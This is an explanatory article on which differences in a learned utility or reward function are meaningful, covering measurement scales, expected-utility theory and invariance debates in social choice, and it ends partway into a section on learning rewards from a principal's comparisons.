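# Meaningful differences in utility learned from a principal's preferences

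## What is a learned utility, and when does a difference in it mean anything?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome a person might face, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Economists and decision theorists have long used utility functions to describe choice. AI researchers use them to give a system a goal, and because hardly anyone can write down their own utility function, the system often learns one by fitting numbers to a person's choices or to their answers when asked to compare options. The person whose preferences the system learns and acts on is the *principal*, and the numbers it then assigns to outcomes are a *learned utility*. For a system that acts over many steps, the learned utility is usually a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step from one situation to the next. Training then searches for a *policy*, a rule for what the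 system does in each situation, that earns a high total reward.

The numbers in a learned utility depend partly on the principal's preferences and partly on the scale someone chose. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scores an outcome by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. Doubling every weight doubles every score but leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. The paper therefore treats all lists of weights that differ only by a positive multiplier as one utility function, and represents that function by the list that adds up to 1. Weights of 2 and 1 become 2/3 and 1/3, as do weights of 200 and 100.

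Reward learning has the same ambiguity. *UBP2* (2026) concerns systems that learn from comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. Each answer shows which stretch is better but leaves the scale of the reward open, so a family of reward functions fits every possible answer equally well. The paper therefore treats the learned function as a stand-in from the same family as the principal's "true" reward, and does not claim to recover the true reward itself.

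"Difference" has two meanings here. Within a single utility function, it is the gap between the utilities of two outcomes, so outcomes with utilities 1 and 4 differ by 3. It can also mean the distance between two utility functions, such as a system's learned utility and the principal's own. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the second meaning. It starts with a set of candidate utility functions, uses questions to shrink the set, and tracks the shrinkage with a measure of distance between functions. Before measuring any distance, it normalises the candidates by applying a rule that fixes the unit and zero point of each. Without this step, two candidates that agree about everything the principal wants could still look far apart.

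### What survives a change of numbers

Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent features of things, addresses this problem in general form. It grew partly out of a dispute in a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, whose 19 members debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation and ended as divided as they began. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, suggested that they had been arguing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers keep all the information the scale is meant to carry. Such a change is called an *admissible transformation*.

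The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, based on which minerals scratch which. The scratch test gives only an order, so the scale is *ordinal*. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, and the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 7 and 8.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are *interval* scales, on which both the unit and the zero are conventions. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the number by 9/5 and adds 32. Ten degrees Celsius is therefore 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as warm" is true on one scale and false on the other. Equal steps stay equal, because every ten-degree step in Celsius is an 18-degree step in Fahrenheit. Any change that multiplies every number by the same positive number and then adds the same constant is a *positive affine transformation*.

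Mass has a real zero, so only the unit is left to choose. A sack that weighs twice as much as another in kilograms also weighs twice as much in pounds, which makes mass a *ratio* scale. Interval and ratio scales are both *cardinal*, meaning that they represent the relative size of gaps as well as order. Counting leaves nothing to choose, because a count has its own unit. Stevens at first classed counting as a ratio scale, but such scales were later called *absolute*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, gives the number of pages in a book as an example, and finds it absurd to suppose that a single number likewise represents how well off a person is.

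This classification provides a test of meaning: a statement about measured things is meaningful if its truth survives every admissible transformation of the scale. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) mentions a case where this test matters. Health surveys ask people to rate their health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor, and statisticians commonly code the answers as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The grades are only ordinal, so 10, 4, 3, 2, 1 would be just as valid. Under the usual coding, a pair of patients who answer "excellent" and "poor" averages 3, the same as a pair who both answer "good". Under the other coding, the first pair averages 5.5 and the second still averages 3. The claim that the two pairs are equally healthy on average therefore fails the test, because its truth depends on the coding.

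Stevens conceded that, in practice, psychologists routinely average ordinal data, often with fruitful results. He saw little good in outlawing this, but asked for caution about the conclusions. Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* that some scales fall between Stevens's ordinal and interval types.

The type of scale also depends on the measuring procedure. Scratch tests measure hardness only on an ordinal scale, but other tests, such as Brinell, Vickers and Knoop, allow ratio scales for the same property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out. So we need to know what questions the principal has answered before we can say whether their preferences are measured on an ordinal scale.

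### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Early in the twentieth century, many economists thought that a person's choices could reveal only the order of their preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explains their reasoning. If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer can assign the drinks utilities of 3, 2 and 1, but 100, 0 and −8 fit your choices equally well. Learning systems can face the same limit. In an example from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a model is given only a person's choices from various sets of options, and it recovers the underlying utilities only up to an increasing transformation, as on any ordinal scale.

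The way past this limit is to ask about risk. Frank Ramsey saw this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. Suppose the person can also choose among lotteries, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability:

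EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), where the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ add up to 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what a person's preferences must be like for such a formula to describe them. In Schwarz's presentation there are five conditions, the axioms of the theory:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, and the same goes for indifference.
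- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y. No outcome is so good or so terrible that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- **Independence.** If the person likes X at least as well as Y, then swapping Y for X inside a lottery, with the rest of the lottery unchanged, never makes the lottery worse.
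- **Reduction.** Only the final probabilities matter. A lottery whose prize is another lottery is worth the same as a one-stage lottery with the same overall chances.

The theorem has two parts. First, the preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Second, this function is unique except for its unit and zero. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) describes it as determined "up to a positive affine transformation". If u represents the preferences, then so does v = au + b for any b and any a greater than 0, and no other function does. This utility is therefore on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius.

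Say a principal ranks three outcomes, with C above B and B above A. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set u(A) = 0 and u(B) = 1. To find u(C), we offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with some probability and A otherwise, and vary the probability until she is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the probability of C is 1/4. Then B and the lottery have the same expected utility, so 1 = 1/4 × u(C) + 3/4 × 0, and u(C) = 4. From the ranking alone, u(C) could have been any number above 1.

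The method looks circular because it assumes that the principal maximises expected utility in order to find out what her utilities are. Schwarz replies that it runs the principle backwards, from choices to desires, and that measuring anything unobservable requires an assumption about how it shows up in what we can observe. Measuring temperature requires one too. The physicist Ernst Mach noted in 1896 that thermometer fluids expand at rates that are not proportional to one another, and concluded that equal steps in temperature have no definite meaning until someone chooses a standard fluid. Lotteries play the fluid's role in measuring utility. A statement about the size of a utility difference is therefore a statement about which risks the principal would accept, and any oddity in her attitude to risk will affect it.

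The assumption can also fail. Schwarz describes Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains, home over Rome, and the mountains over home. Because his preferences form a cycle, no assignment of numbers can give the preferred option in each pair the higher number. The theorem covers principals who satisfy the axioms. For anyone else, a learned utility at best approximates preferences that have no exact numerical form.

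### Four ways to write three utilities

The principal just described has utilities (0, 1, 4) for A, B and C. A system might instead have learned any of three other sets of numbers. All four sets rank the outcomes in the same order, so they are interchangeable on an ordinal scale.

| Utilities of A, B, C | C divided by B | Gap from A to B, as a share of the gap from A to C | Chance of C (otherwise A) that matches B | Better option: B, or a fair coin toss between A and C |
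|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 4) | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | coin toss |
| (0, 2, 8) | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | coin toss |
| (10, 11, 14) | about 1.27 | 1/4 | 1/4 | coin toss |
| (0, 3, 4) | about 1.33 | 3/4 | 3/4 | B |

The second row doubles the first row's utilities, and the third adds 10 to them. Both are positive affine transformations, so a system that maximises expected utility would make the same choices among lotteries with any of the first three rows. With the last row, it would choose B over a coin toss between A and C, because B's utility of 3 is higher than the toss's average of 2. A principal whose utilities are (0, 1, 4) would prefer the toss.

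The algebra behind the third column is short. Replace u by au + b. When one utility is subtracted from another, b drops out, and when one gap is divided by another, a drops out as well:

(v(B) − v(A)) / (v(C) − v(A)) = a(u(B) − u(A)) / a(u(C) − u(A)) = (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)).

The claim that C is "four times as good" as B is not protected in this way. C's utility is four times B's in the first two rows but only about a quarter more in the third, although all three rows describe the same principal. The third and fourth rows give nearly the same ratio, yet they describe different people. Comparisons of sums also change between rows. A and B together have less utility than C in the first row (1 against 4) and more in the third (21 against 14). Levels are arbitrary too. A's utility can be set to 0 or 10, and subtracting 2 from every number in the first row would make both A and B negative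 without making either of them bad.

Although an expected utility is a sum, replacing u with au + b doesn't change the ranking of options. The probabilities add up to 1, so a lottery's expected utility becomes a times its old value plus b, just as a sure outcome's utility does.

The other sense of "difference", the distance between two functions, can mislead when it is calculated from raw numbers. The total distance from (0, 1, 4), summed over the outcomes, is 5 for (0, 2, 8), 30 for (10, 11, 14) and 2 for (0, 3, 4). The last is the closest, yet it is the only one of the three that would lead a system to act against the principal's wishes. Normalising so that A is 0 and C is 1 fixes this, because the first three rows all become (0, 1/4, 1) and the last becomes (0, 3/4, 1).

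### Does the word "utils" mislead?

People who know the theorem still make mistakes. Two discussions on LessWrong, a forum with many posts on decision theory and AI, covered how to talk about utility in ways that make these mistakes less likely.

*Pinpointing Utility*, by a user called nyan_sandwich, argues that saying a day spent as a whale has a utility of "10.3 Awesomes" means nothing on its own. According to the post, the only legitimate operations on utilities are comparing them and averaging them over probabilities, and anything else is a type error. To get a meaningful figure, one must divide one difference in utility by another. Calling the whale day "500 tasty sandwiches better than a normal day" takes a normal day as the baseline and the improvement from one sandwich as the unit. It means that someone is indifferent between a normal day with a sandwich and a normal day with a 1/500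 chance of becoming a whale, not that they would swap a day as a whale for 500 sandwiches. The figure is useful because it constrains other choices. If the sandwich is also worth a 30% chance of sun in place of rain, then certain sun must be worth a 1/150 chance of being a whale.

According to the post, beliefs about value that have nothing to do with risk don't determine a person's utility function. Someone may think each further year of life is as valuable as the last and still refuse a gamble that doubles her remaining years with 60% probability and otherwise kills her. If her utility were proportional to years, she would prefer to take the gamble, so her utility function must have a different shape.

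A commenter objected to the post's picture of utility as a space in which one measures distances. The commenter wrote that, for a mathematician, a "utility function" is an "equivalence class of functions on outcomes", meaning all the functions that positive affine transformations turn into one another. For example, (0, 1, 4), (0, 2, 8) and (10, 11, 14) are the same utility function. Nyan_sandwich preferred to think in units and baselines, as an engineer would, and called the two views "basically the same thing". They are mathematically the same, but the commenter's version makes it clearer that a single difference in utility has no size on its own. With only two outcomes, heads and tails, there are just three equivalence classes: heads is better, tails is better, or they are equal. A preference can be called large or small only when a third outcome provides another difference to compare it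 with.

*Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) extends the same idea by constructing an algebraic object for any transitive preference relation before choosing any numbers. Each numerical utility function is then one way of mapping that object into an ordered set of values. When the preferences leave some options unranked, the construction yields a family of utility functions instead of a single one, and the size of the family indicates how much about the agent's values remains undetermined.

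The other forum post, *Terminology suggestion*, from May 2013, argues that the word "utils" encourages people to add and double utilities because it sounds like a quantity, as metres and kilograms do. It proposes "degrees utility" instead, since people used to thermometers know not to add two temperatures. Several readers were unconvinced. One found the phrase clumsy and saw no reason to depart from academic usage. Another pointed out that it is also misleading, because 54 degrees Fahrenheit is warmer than 34 wherever it is measured, but a utility of 54 for one person cannot be compared in that way with a utility of 34 for another.

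The longest exchange was about whether utilities can be added. A commenter said this is routine and cited the expected-utility formula. The post's author replied that the formula adds utilities multiplied by probabilities that sum to 1, and gave a counterexample to adding them without that constraint. If two outcomes have utilities 1 and 2, three times the first exceeds the second. Subtracting 2 from both leaves the preferences unchanged, but three times the first is now −3, which is less than the second's 0. The commenter then argued that people who talk about utilities usually mean differences, so the utility of a banana is the utility of having one minus the utility of not having one. The author doubted that people usually mean this, but accepted that differences can be added. That seems to be the most useful result of the thread. Most of the trouble comes from not stating a baseline,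 which renaming the unit would not fix.

Many reward-learning systems use the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that a person prefers one option to another to the gap between the options' utilities. The gaps in the learned numbers therefore look informative even when nobody has asked the principal about a lottery. Which differences in a learned utility, between outcomes or between whole functions, reflect something about the principal, and which come only from the scale? In welfare economics and philosophy, Morreau and Weymark, and also Nebel, distinguish a real change in how well off someone is from a representational change in the numbers alone. Should that distinction decide which differences in a learned utility count?

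## How does a gain in welfare differ from a change of unit?

The distinction comes from social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to rank outcomes, such as tax systems or health policies, when one is better for some people and another is better for others. A theorist describes each outcome by a list of numbers, one for each person's welfare, and then looks for a rule that ranks the lists. If Ann's welfare is 2 and Bob's is 4, the list is (2, 4). A utilitarian rule ranks the lists by their totals, highest first. Other rules give extra weight to people who are badly off.

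### Why the invariance conditions looked compulsory

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based only on each person's ranking of the outcomes can meet four modest requirements at once. The rule should work for every combination of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, compare two outcomes only by how people rank those two, and make nobody a dictator. Amartya Sen traced the impossibility to a lack of information. In 1970 he replaced the rankings with utility functions, whose numbers can also represent how large a gain is and how one person's welfare compares with another's.

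A rule for ranking outcomes might depend on features of the welfare numbers that represent nothing. Invariance conditions guard against this. The theorist decides what the numbers mean, which determines the admissible transformations, and then requires the rule to rank the outcomes in the same way after any of them. The less the numbers mean, the more transformations are admissible and the harder the condition is to satisfy. If welfare is ordinal and can't be compared between people, we can apply a different increasing function to each person's numbers. If we also want the rule to count it as an improvement whenever someone gains and nobody loses, then, as Nebel explains, only serial dictatorships are left, in which one person's welfare settles the ranking and a second person's welfare breaks ties. Cardinal welfare leads to the same result if comparisons between people remain impossible.

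A ratio scale shared by everyone is far more informative. The only admissible change is to multiply all the numbers by the same positive number, which yields a condition that Nebel calls *multiplicative invariance*:

Multiplying every number in two lists by the same positive number k never changes which list is better, or whether the two are equally good.

A rule that ranks (2, 2) above (1, 4) must therefore also rank (6, 6) above (3, 12). This seems hard to deny. Suppose one person measures welfare in utils and another in shmutils, with 3 shmutils to the util. Then (2, 2) and (1, 4) in utils are (6, 6) and (3, 12) in shmutils. A rule that changed the ranking would apparently make the better outcome depend on the unit, like a job-seeker who prefers one offer when the salaries are in dollars and the other when they are in cents. The only way to avoid this conclusion seemed to be an absolute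 scale with a natural unit of welfare, and hardly anyone believes that there is one.

### Sen's observation and a two-person example

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, describes conditions of this kind as ways of making some information "inadmissible" in judgements about welfare. He also saw that they exclude more than their justification supports. In a passage quoted by Morreau and Weymark, he points out that doubling all the welfare numbers can mean either that everyone has become better off or that someone has halved the unit. It is reasonable to require that the ranking stay the same when the unit is halved. Requiring this when everyone's welfare rises is, in his words, "quite a restriction", because the right ranking might depend on how well off people are on average. The standard conditions impose both requirements. Since welfare has no natural unit, we cannot tell from the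 numbers which of the two happened.

Sen did not pursue the problem further. Morreau and Weymark did, using an example with two people. They suggest life expectancy at birth as a concrete measure of welfare, so the numbers here are years of life. The example's rule for comparing two outcomes sets a minimum acceptable level of 25 years. If both people reach the minimum in both outcomes, the outcome with the larger total is better. If anyone falls short in either outcome, the outcome whose worst-off person has more years is better.

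| Situation | Outcome x | Outcome y | Minimum acceptable level | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 25 | x |
| Every life halved, in years | (20, 35) | (25, 25) | 25 | y |
| Every life halved, in half-years | (40, 70) | (50, 50) | 50 | y |

With the original lives, nobody is below the minimum, so the rule compares totals, and x is better with 110 years to y's 100. If some misfortune halves every life, x leaves one person with 20 years, which is below the minimum. The rule then compares the worst-off people instead, and y is better with 25 years to x's 20. If a statistician then records these shortened lives in half-years, the numbers return to their original values, but the minimum becomes 50 half-years, so y is still better.

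Sen's framework excludes this rule, although nothing about it seems confused. One standard requirement, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, makes the ranking of two outcomes depend only on their utilities. The original lives measured in years and the shortened lives measured in half-years have the same numbers, so they must have the same ranking. The invariance condition adds that the shortened lives must have the same ranking in half-years as in years. Each requirement seems harmless, but under both of them the ranking cannot change when everybody's life is halved.

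Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to add scales to the rule's input, which now consists of a set of utility functions and the scales on which someone wrote the numbers. A scale consists of the permitted numbers, in order, and an interpretation that fixes what each of them means. Independence then applies only to comparisons on one fixed scale, so it no longer links the first row of the table to the last. Invariance applies only when the numbers and the scale change together so that every person is exactly as well off as before. Morreau and Weymark deny that this makes the rule depend on something other than welfare. They compare it to saying that a length is *l* and then adding that the measurement is in metres, which does not bring in a consideration besides length.

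The change weakens some well-known theorems. In 1977, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed that utilitarianism is the only rule that treats people alike, counts any gain without a loss as an improvement, and has the invariance appropriate to a cardinal scale on which people's gains and losses are comparable. In the new framework, the invariance condition only translates the ranking for one scale into the ranking for another. The theorist can start with any ranking that meets the other two requirements, so utilitarianism no longer follows.

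### What multiplicative invariance rules out

Nebel came to the same problem by way of a book, Matthew Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019). Adler is a prioritarian: he holds that a gain of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. His rule puts each person's welfare through a function that rises ever more slowly, and then adds up the results. Many functions have this shape, but Adler accepts multiplicative invariance, which leaves only one family of them, the Atkinson functions. A typical member is

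g(w) = 2√w.

Negative numbers have no real square root, and some lives may be so full of suffering that their welfare is below zero. If even one person has such a life, the sum has no value and the rule cannot rank anything. Moving the zero point down to the worst available level does not help, as Nebel shows with another example. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3 units. With the zero at their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the square-root rule favours helping both. If we add an option that would make each of them 100 units worse off, the zero moves down, the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule favours helping Bob alone.

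No prioritarian rule of this kind, whether or not it uses square roots, can satisfy multiplicative invariance if welfare can be either positive or negative. The proof needs four people, all starting at a welfare of 0.

- If the rule has no sudden jumps, there is some amount w for which a gain of 1 to one person exactly makes up for a loss of w to another. So (1, −w, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
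- By multiplicative invariance, (2, −2w, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
- Starting from (2, −2w, 0, 0), move 1 unit from the first person to the third, and w units from the fourth person to the second. The result is (1, −w, 1, −w). Both transfers go from someone better off to someone worse off and narrow the gap between them, so a prioritarian must count them as improvements. Hence (1, −w, 1, −w) is better than (0, 0, 0, 0).
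- But (1, −w, 1, −w) is also what we get by making the original trade twice, with two separate pairs of people. Prioritarians evaluate each person's welfare independently of everyone else's, so two neutral trades are still neutral, and (1, −w, 1, −w) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). This is a contradiction.

Other views violate multiplicative invariance more simply. Suppose that people below a welfare level of 50 have some priority, and that above 50 only the total matters. Compare (45, 45) with (60, 30). The totals are equal, but Bob is below the threshold in both and does better in the first, so (45, 45) is better. Doubling everyone's welfare gives (90, 90) and (120, 60). Both people are now above 50 in both outcomes and the totals are still equal, so the outcomes are equally good, and doubling has changed the ranking.

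It also rules out critical-level utilitarianism, according to which adding a person to the population makes things worse unless that person's welfare is above some positive level. If the level is 5, adding someone at 1 to a world with one person at 10 is bad. If everyone were ten times better off, the added person would be at 10, which is above 5, so adding them would be good.

Some egalitarian views have the same problem. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm recalled the agreement that ended the French strikes of May 1968, which raised everyone's pay by the same percentage. Labourers on 80 pounds a month received 10 more, and executives on 800 received 100 more. The radicals felt cheated because they measured inequality by the absolute gap in pay, which had grown. Someone who measures inequality of welfare this way may prefer (0, 4) to (1, 1), because it doubles the total and creates only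 a small gap, but reject (0, 100) in favour of (25, 25).

Nebel doesn't argue for any of these views. They may all be false, but he thinks it would be strange to learn this from the fact that welfare has no natural unit.

### Welfare as a quantity with a unit

Nebel begins with physics to explain where the argument from utils and shmutils goes wrong. In the law that force equals mass times acceleration, "mass" stands for a quantity such as 5 kg, which isn't a number. Numbers can always be added and compared, but nobody can add 10 square kilograms to 3 kilograms, or say whether 5 kg is more than 4 metres. If we strip off the units, we can calculate 10 + 3 = 13, but the same calculation in grams gives 10,003,000, which is about 769,462 times as much and bears no interesting relation to 13.

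Nebel proposes that welfare levels are quantities of this sort. Ann's welfare is never simply 2. It may be 2 utils, which is also 6 shmutils if there are 3 shmutils to the util. "Multiplying everyone's welfare by 3" can then describe either of two operations:

- **Converting the unit.** We multiply 2 utils by the conversion factor, 3 shmutils per util. Because 3 shmutils and 1 util are the same amount of welfare, the factor equals 1, and the result is the quantity we started with. In the same way, 1 kg is 1,000 g.
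- **Multiplying by a pure number.** We multiply 2 utils by 3 and get 6 utils. Ann is better off than she was, and the differences between her and other people have changed as well.

If a rule ranks lists of quantities, converting the unit cannot affect the ranking, because the lists stay the same. The arbitrariness of the unit can justify only this kind of invariance. Multiplicative invariance concerns multiplying the quantities by a pure number, which really changes them and may be a good reason to rank the outcomes differently. The two operations look alike only if we drop the units and write both results as 6.

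In the threshold example, the threshold of 50 utils is itself a quantity of welfare, so its number changes with the unit. In a unit half the size, the choice between (45, 45) and (60, 30) becomes a choice between (90, 90) and (120, 60), and the threshold becomes 100. Bob is still below it, and the first outcome is still better. If everyone's welfare really doubles, the outcomes are (90, 90) and (120, 60) in utils, but the threshold stays at 50 utils and the two outcomes are equally good. Caring about a threshold therefore does not commit anyone to a natural unit, just as a cook can care whether water has reached 100 degrees Celsius without believing that Celsius is the one correct temperature scale.

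### A constant that carries a unit

Some rules need repair before they can take quantities as inputs. The Kolm-Pollak family of prioritarian rules, which works for positive and negative welfare alike, puts each person's welfare through the function

g(w) = −e^(−λw)

and adds up the results. Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and λ is a positive constant that governs how strongly the rule favours the worse off. Writers on the subject usually treat λ as a number. But if w is a quantity of welfare, then so is λw, and raising e to the power of "2 utils" makes no sense, because an exponent must be a pure number. So λ must carry the unit 1/util, which cancels the unit of w. Nebel calls such a term a *dimensional constant*, and compares it to the gravitational constant, which has units that make the two sides of Newton's law match.

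The calculation in the table adapts an example from *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023). It compares an equal outcome with an unequal one, first as they stand, then after everyone's welfare actually doubles, and then with welfare measured in a unit half the size, so that 1 util is 2 shmutils.

| Situation | Equal outcome | Unequal outcome | λ | Sum for equal outcome | Sum for unequal outcome | Better outcome |
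|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare, in utils | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 1) | 1 per util | −1.213 | −1.147 | unequal |
| Everyone's welfare doubled, in utils | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 1 per util | −0.736 | −0.742 | equal |
| Original welfare, in shmutils | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 per shmutil | −1.213 | −1.147 | unequal |

The welfare numbers are the same after the real doubling as after the change of unit, but the rankings differ. A change of unit also changes λ, so every exponent keeps its value, whereas a real doubling leaves λ fixed and doubles the exponents. The ranking reverses because of the curve's shape. Where welfare is small compared with 1/λ, the curve is almost straight and the rule nearly adds up welfare. At higher levels, the curve bends more and the worse-off person's level matters more.

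Exponential growth has the same structure, which Nebel illustrates with trees that start at 1 metre and double in height every year until someone cuts them down. Ann lets one tree grow for 1 year and another for 2, while Bob lets both of his grow for a year and nine months. Ann's trees average 3 metres and Bob's about 3.4. Expressing the growing times in months, as 12, 24 and 21, doesn't change these heights. But if the trees had grown for 12, 24 and 21 *years*, Ann's would be far taller on average. Multiplying every growing time by 12 reverses the result, even though time has no natural unit and a month serves as well as a year. The correct formula for height after time t is h(t) = h(0) × 2^(t / 1 year), where "1 year" is a dimensional constant. Anyone who leaves it out and treats t as a plain number will get the wrong height when they switch to months. Nebel compares rejecting Kolm-Pollak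 rules because welfare has no natural unit to insisting, without looking at any evidence, that nothing can grow exponentially.

### Disagreements about the remedy

Morreau and Weymark also reject the inference from an arbitrary unit to multiplicative invariance, but Nebel thinks their alternative gives up too much. In their framework, a change of scale changes how the rule ranks lists of numbers. That seems to him to abandon the search for one function that ranks distributions of welfare, whichever of several equivalent scales we use to describe them. Their framework partly answers this objection because it does define a single function, with numbers and scales as its inputs. Once that function ranks the outcomes for one scale, the invariance condition determines the ranking for every equivalent scale. In the life-expectancy example, the two approaches agree in every row, since 25 years and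 50 half-years are the same quantity. The dispute here is about which statement of the rule is simpler, and Nebel's version has the advantage that we need to state the threshold only once.

*Ethics without numbers* later raises a more serious objection. Morreau and Weymark rely on an "interpretation" to give the numbers on a scale their meaning. This is easy for school grades, because a rubric can specify that an A requires outstanding mastery of the material and independence. Morreau and Weymark deliberately give no such rubric for welfare, since people disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of good things. Nebel adds that the formal part of each scale contains only an order, so it is unclear how the framework would distinguish a scale that carries merely ordinal information from one that carries more. This matters because Morreau and Weymark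 say their approach escapes Arrow's impossibility even when welfare is ordinal and comparisons between people are impossible. The interpretation has to supply the extra information, and they do not say how.

Adler defends multiplicative invariance by arguing that two welfare measures that differ only by a common multiplier give the same information about levels, differences and ratios, so a rule that treats them differently must depend on something more. "What additional well-being information can there be?" he asks. Nebel replies that the argument is sound for a change of unit but not for a real multiplication of welfare, which alters levels and differences and preserves only their ratios. Adler might then insist that only ratios matter morally. Nebel allows that this could be true, but it would be an ethical claim that needs its own defence, and some ordinary judgements count against it.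 If the welfare of a wonderful life and of a life barely worth living were both divided by the same very large number, the ratio between them would stay the same, but the wonderful life would presumably become barely worth living.

Dimensional constants have their own drawbacks. Physicists accept the gravitational constant because they know from observation how the force between two bodies varies with mass and distance. Nobody has comparable evidence for λ, and a theory without it is simpler. Nebel concedes this and does not claim that any such constant exists, only that simplicity has to be weighed against a rule's other attractions. He also points out that defenders of thresholds and critical levels were already committed to a special amount of welfare, whether or not they wrote a unit after it. Attaching the unit makes that commitment harder to overlook. Someone who writes "λ = 1" may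 think of it as a convenient default, but a reader who sees "λ = 1 per util" is more likely to ask how much welfare a util is, and why the balance between rich and poor lives should shift at that amount.

### Welfare without numbers

The proposal to treat welfare like mass assumes that welfare levels can be added, divided and multiplied as masses can. *Ethics without numbers* drops this assumption by starting without numbers. Each outcome has a *value* for each person, meaning the degree to which it is good for that person, and a rule ranks lists of these values. The theorist states directly how the values relate to one another. The values may only be ordered, or there may also be facts about the size of the gaps between them or about how they combine. Because this description uses no units, a change of unit cannot be mistaken for a change in welfare.

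Even if welfare is only ordinal, some rules that the old invariance conditions exclude are still possible. One such rule fixes a welfare level θ and ranks an outcome higher if more people are above it. If the counts are equal, the rule favors the outcome in which the worst-off person does better, then the second worst-off, and so on. This uses only comparisons of who is better off than whom. Nebel compares the rule to a collector who keeps only rocks above a certain level on the Mohs scale, which doesn't require treating hardness as more than ordinal. Kolm-Pollak rules also need ratios between welfare levels. In these rules, λ becomes a welfare level, and the exponent contains the ratio of each person's welfare to λ, which is a pure number.

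To get such ratios we need a way of combining things that behaves like addition. For length, we lay two rods end to end. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, sets out five conditions that such a structure must meet:

- "At least as long as" is transitive.
- Any two rods are comparable.
- The grouping makes no difference when we join three rods.
- Adding the same rod to both sides never changes which side is longer.
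- No rod is infinitely longer than another.

When these conditions hold, we can assign numbers so that longer rods have higher numbers and the number for two joined rods is the sum of their numbers. Only the choice of unit is left open, so the result is a ratio scale.

For welfare, it is much less clear what corresponds to joining rods. One candidate is living one life and then another, but Nebel finds that this and the other candidates he considers depend on controversial claims about what makes a life good. Picking a level and calling it zero is not enough, because numbers counted from that level are only distances from it, as degrees Celsius are distances from the freezing point of water. Nebel therefore leaves open whether there is such a thing as the sum of people's welfare.

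If there is, invariance can be derived instead of assumed. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel supposes that welfare can be measured as length can, and asks which rules produce an overall ranking of outcomes with the same additive structure. Only classical utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare even when they contain different numbers of people, meets four requirements: the overall ranking must itself satisfy the five conditions, an outcome that is better for everyone must be better overall, which person has which level of welfare must not matter, and a suitable version of independence must hold.

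Whether a utilitarian adds welfare numbers is partly a matter of notation. If we replace every number u with e^u, the order of welfare levels stays the same, but adding the old numbers corresponds to multiplying the new ones, since e^1 × e^2 = e^3. A utilitarian who used the new numbers would rank outcomes by the product of people's numbers and would still hold the same ethical view. Multiplying every number by a constant would then be the wrong test of invariance, at least when populations differ in size.

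In this framework, the invariance conditions explicitly require what they had previously required by accident, that certain real changes in welfare leave the ranking unchanged. They may still be true. Nebel derives them all from one general principle, Automorphism Invariance. An *automorphism* is a one-to-one mapping of the welfare levels onto themselves that preserves every relation among them, as doubling preserves both order and ratios. The principle requires the same ranking before and after any such mapping, and the case for it rests partly on whether a uniform doubling of everyone's welfare would be a real difference at all. Nebel accepts that, other things equal, a theory that satisfies the principle is preferable. Some violations are plainly unattractive. For example, when people's welfare is merely ordinal, a rule could assign each person an arbitrary utility function and rank the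 outcome with the highest total as best, which would make the moral ranking depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. But that rule needs as many special levels as there are levels of welfare, while a threshold rule needs only one. Nebel thinks that if the ethical case for a threshold rule is strong enough, the loss of simplicity is no reason to reject it.

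## What do a principal's comparisons reveal about the size of a preference?

Error-free comparisons between outcomes that are certain reveal only the order of a principal's preferences, so they can't distinguish utilities of (0, 1, 4) from (0, 3, 4). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example where this matters. A system can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. However big the prize is, the principal ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. If the prize is worth 5, the gamble loses 2.5 on average, and if it is worth 20, the gamble gains 5. The principal's comparisons are the same in both cases, so the system can't learn whether to gamble from them, however many it sees.

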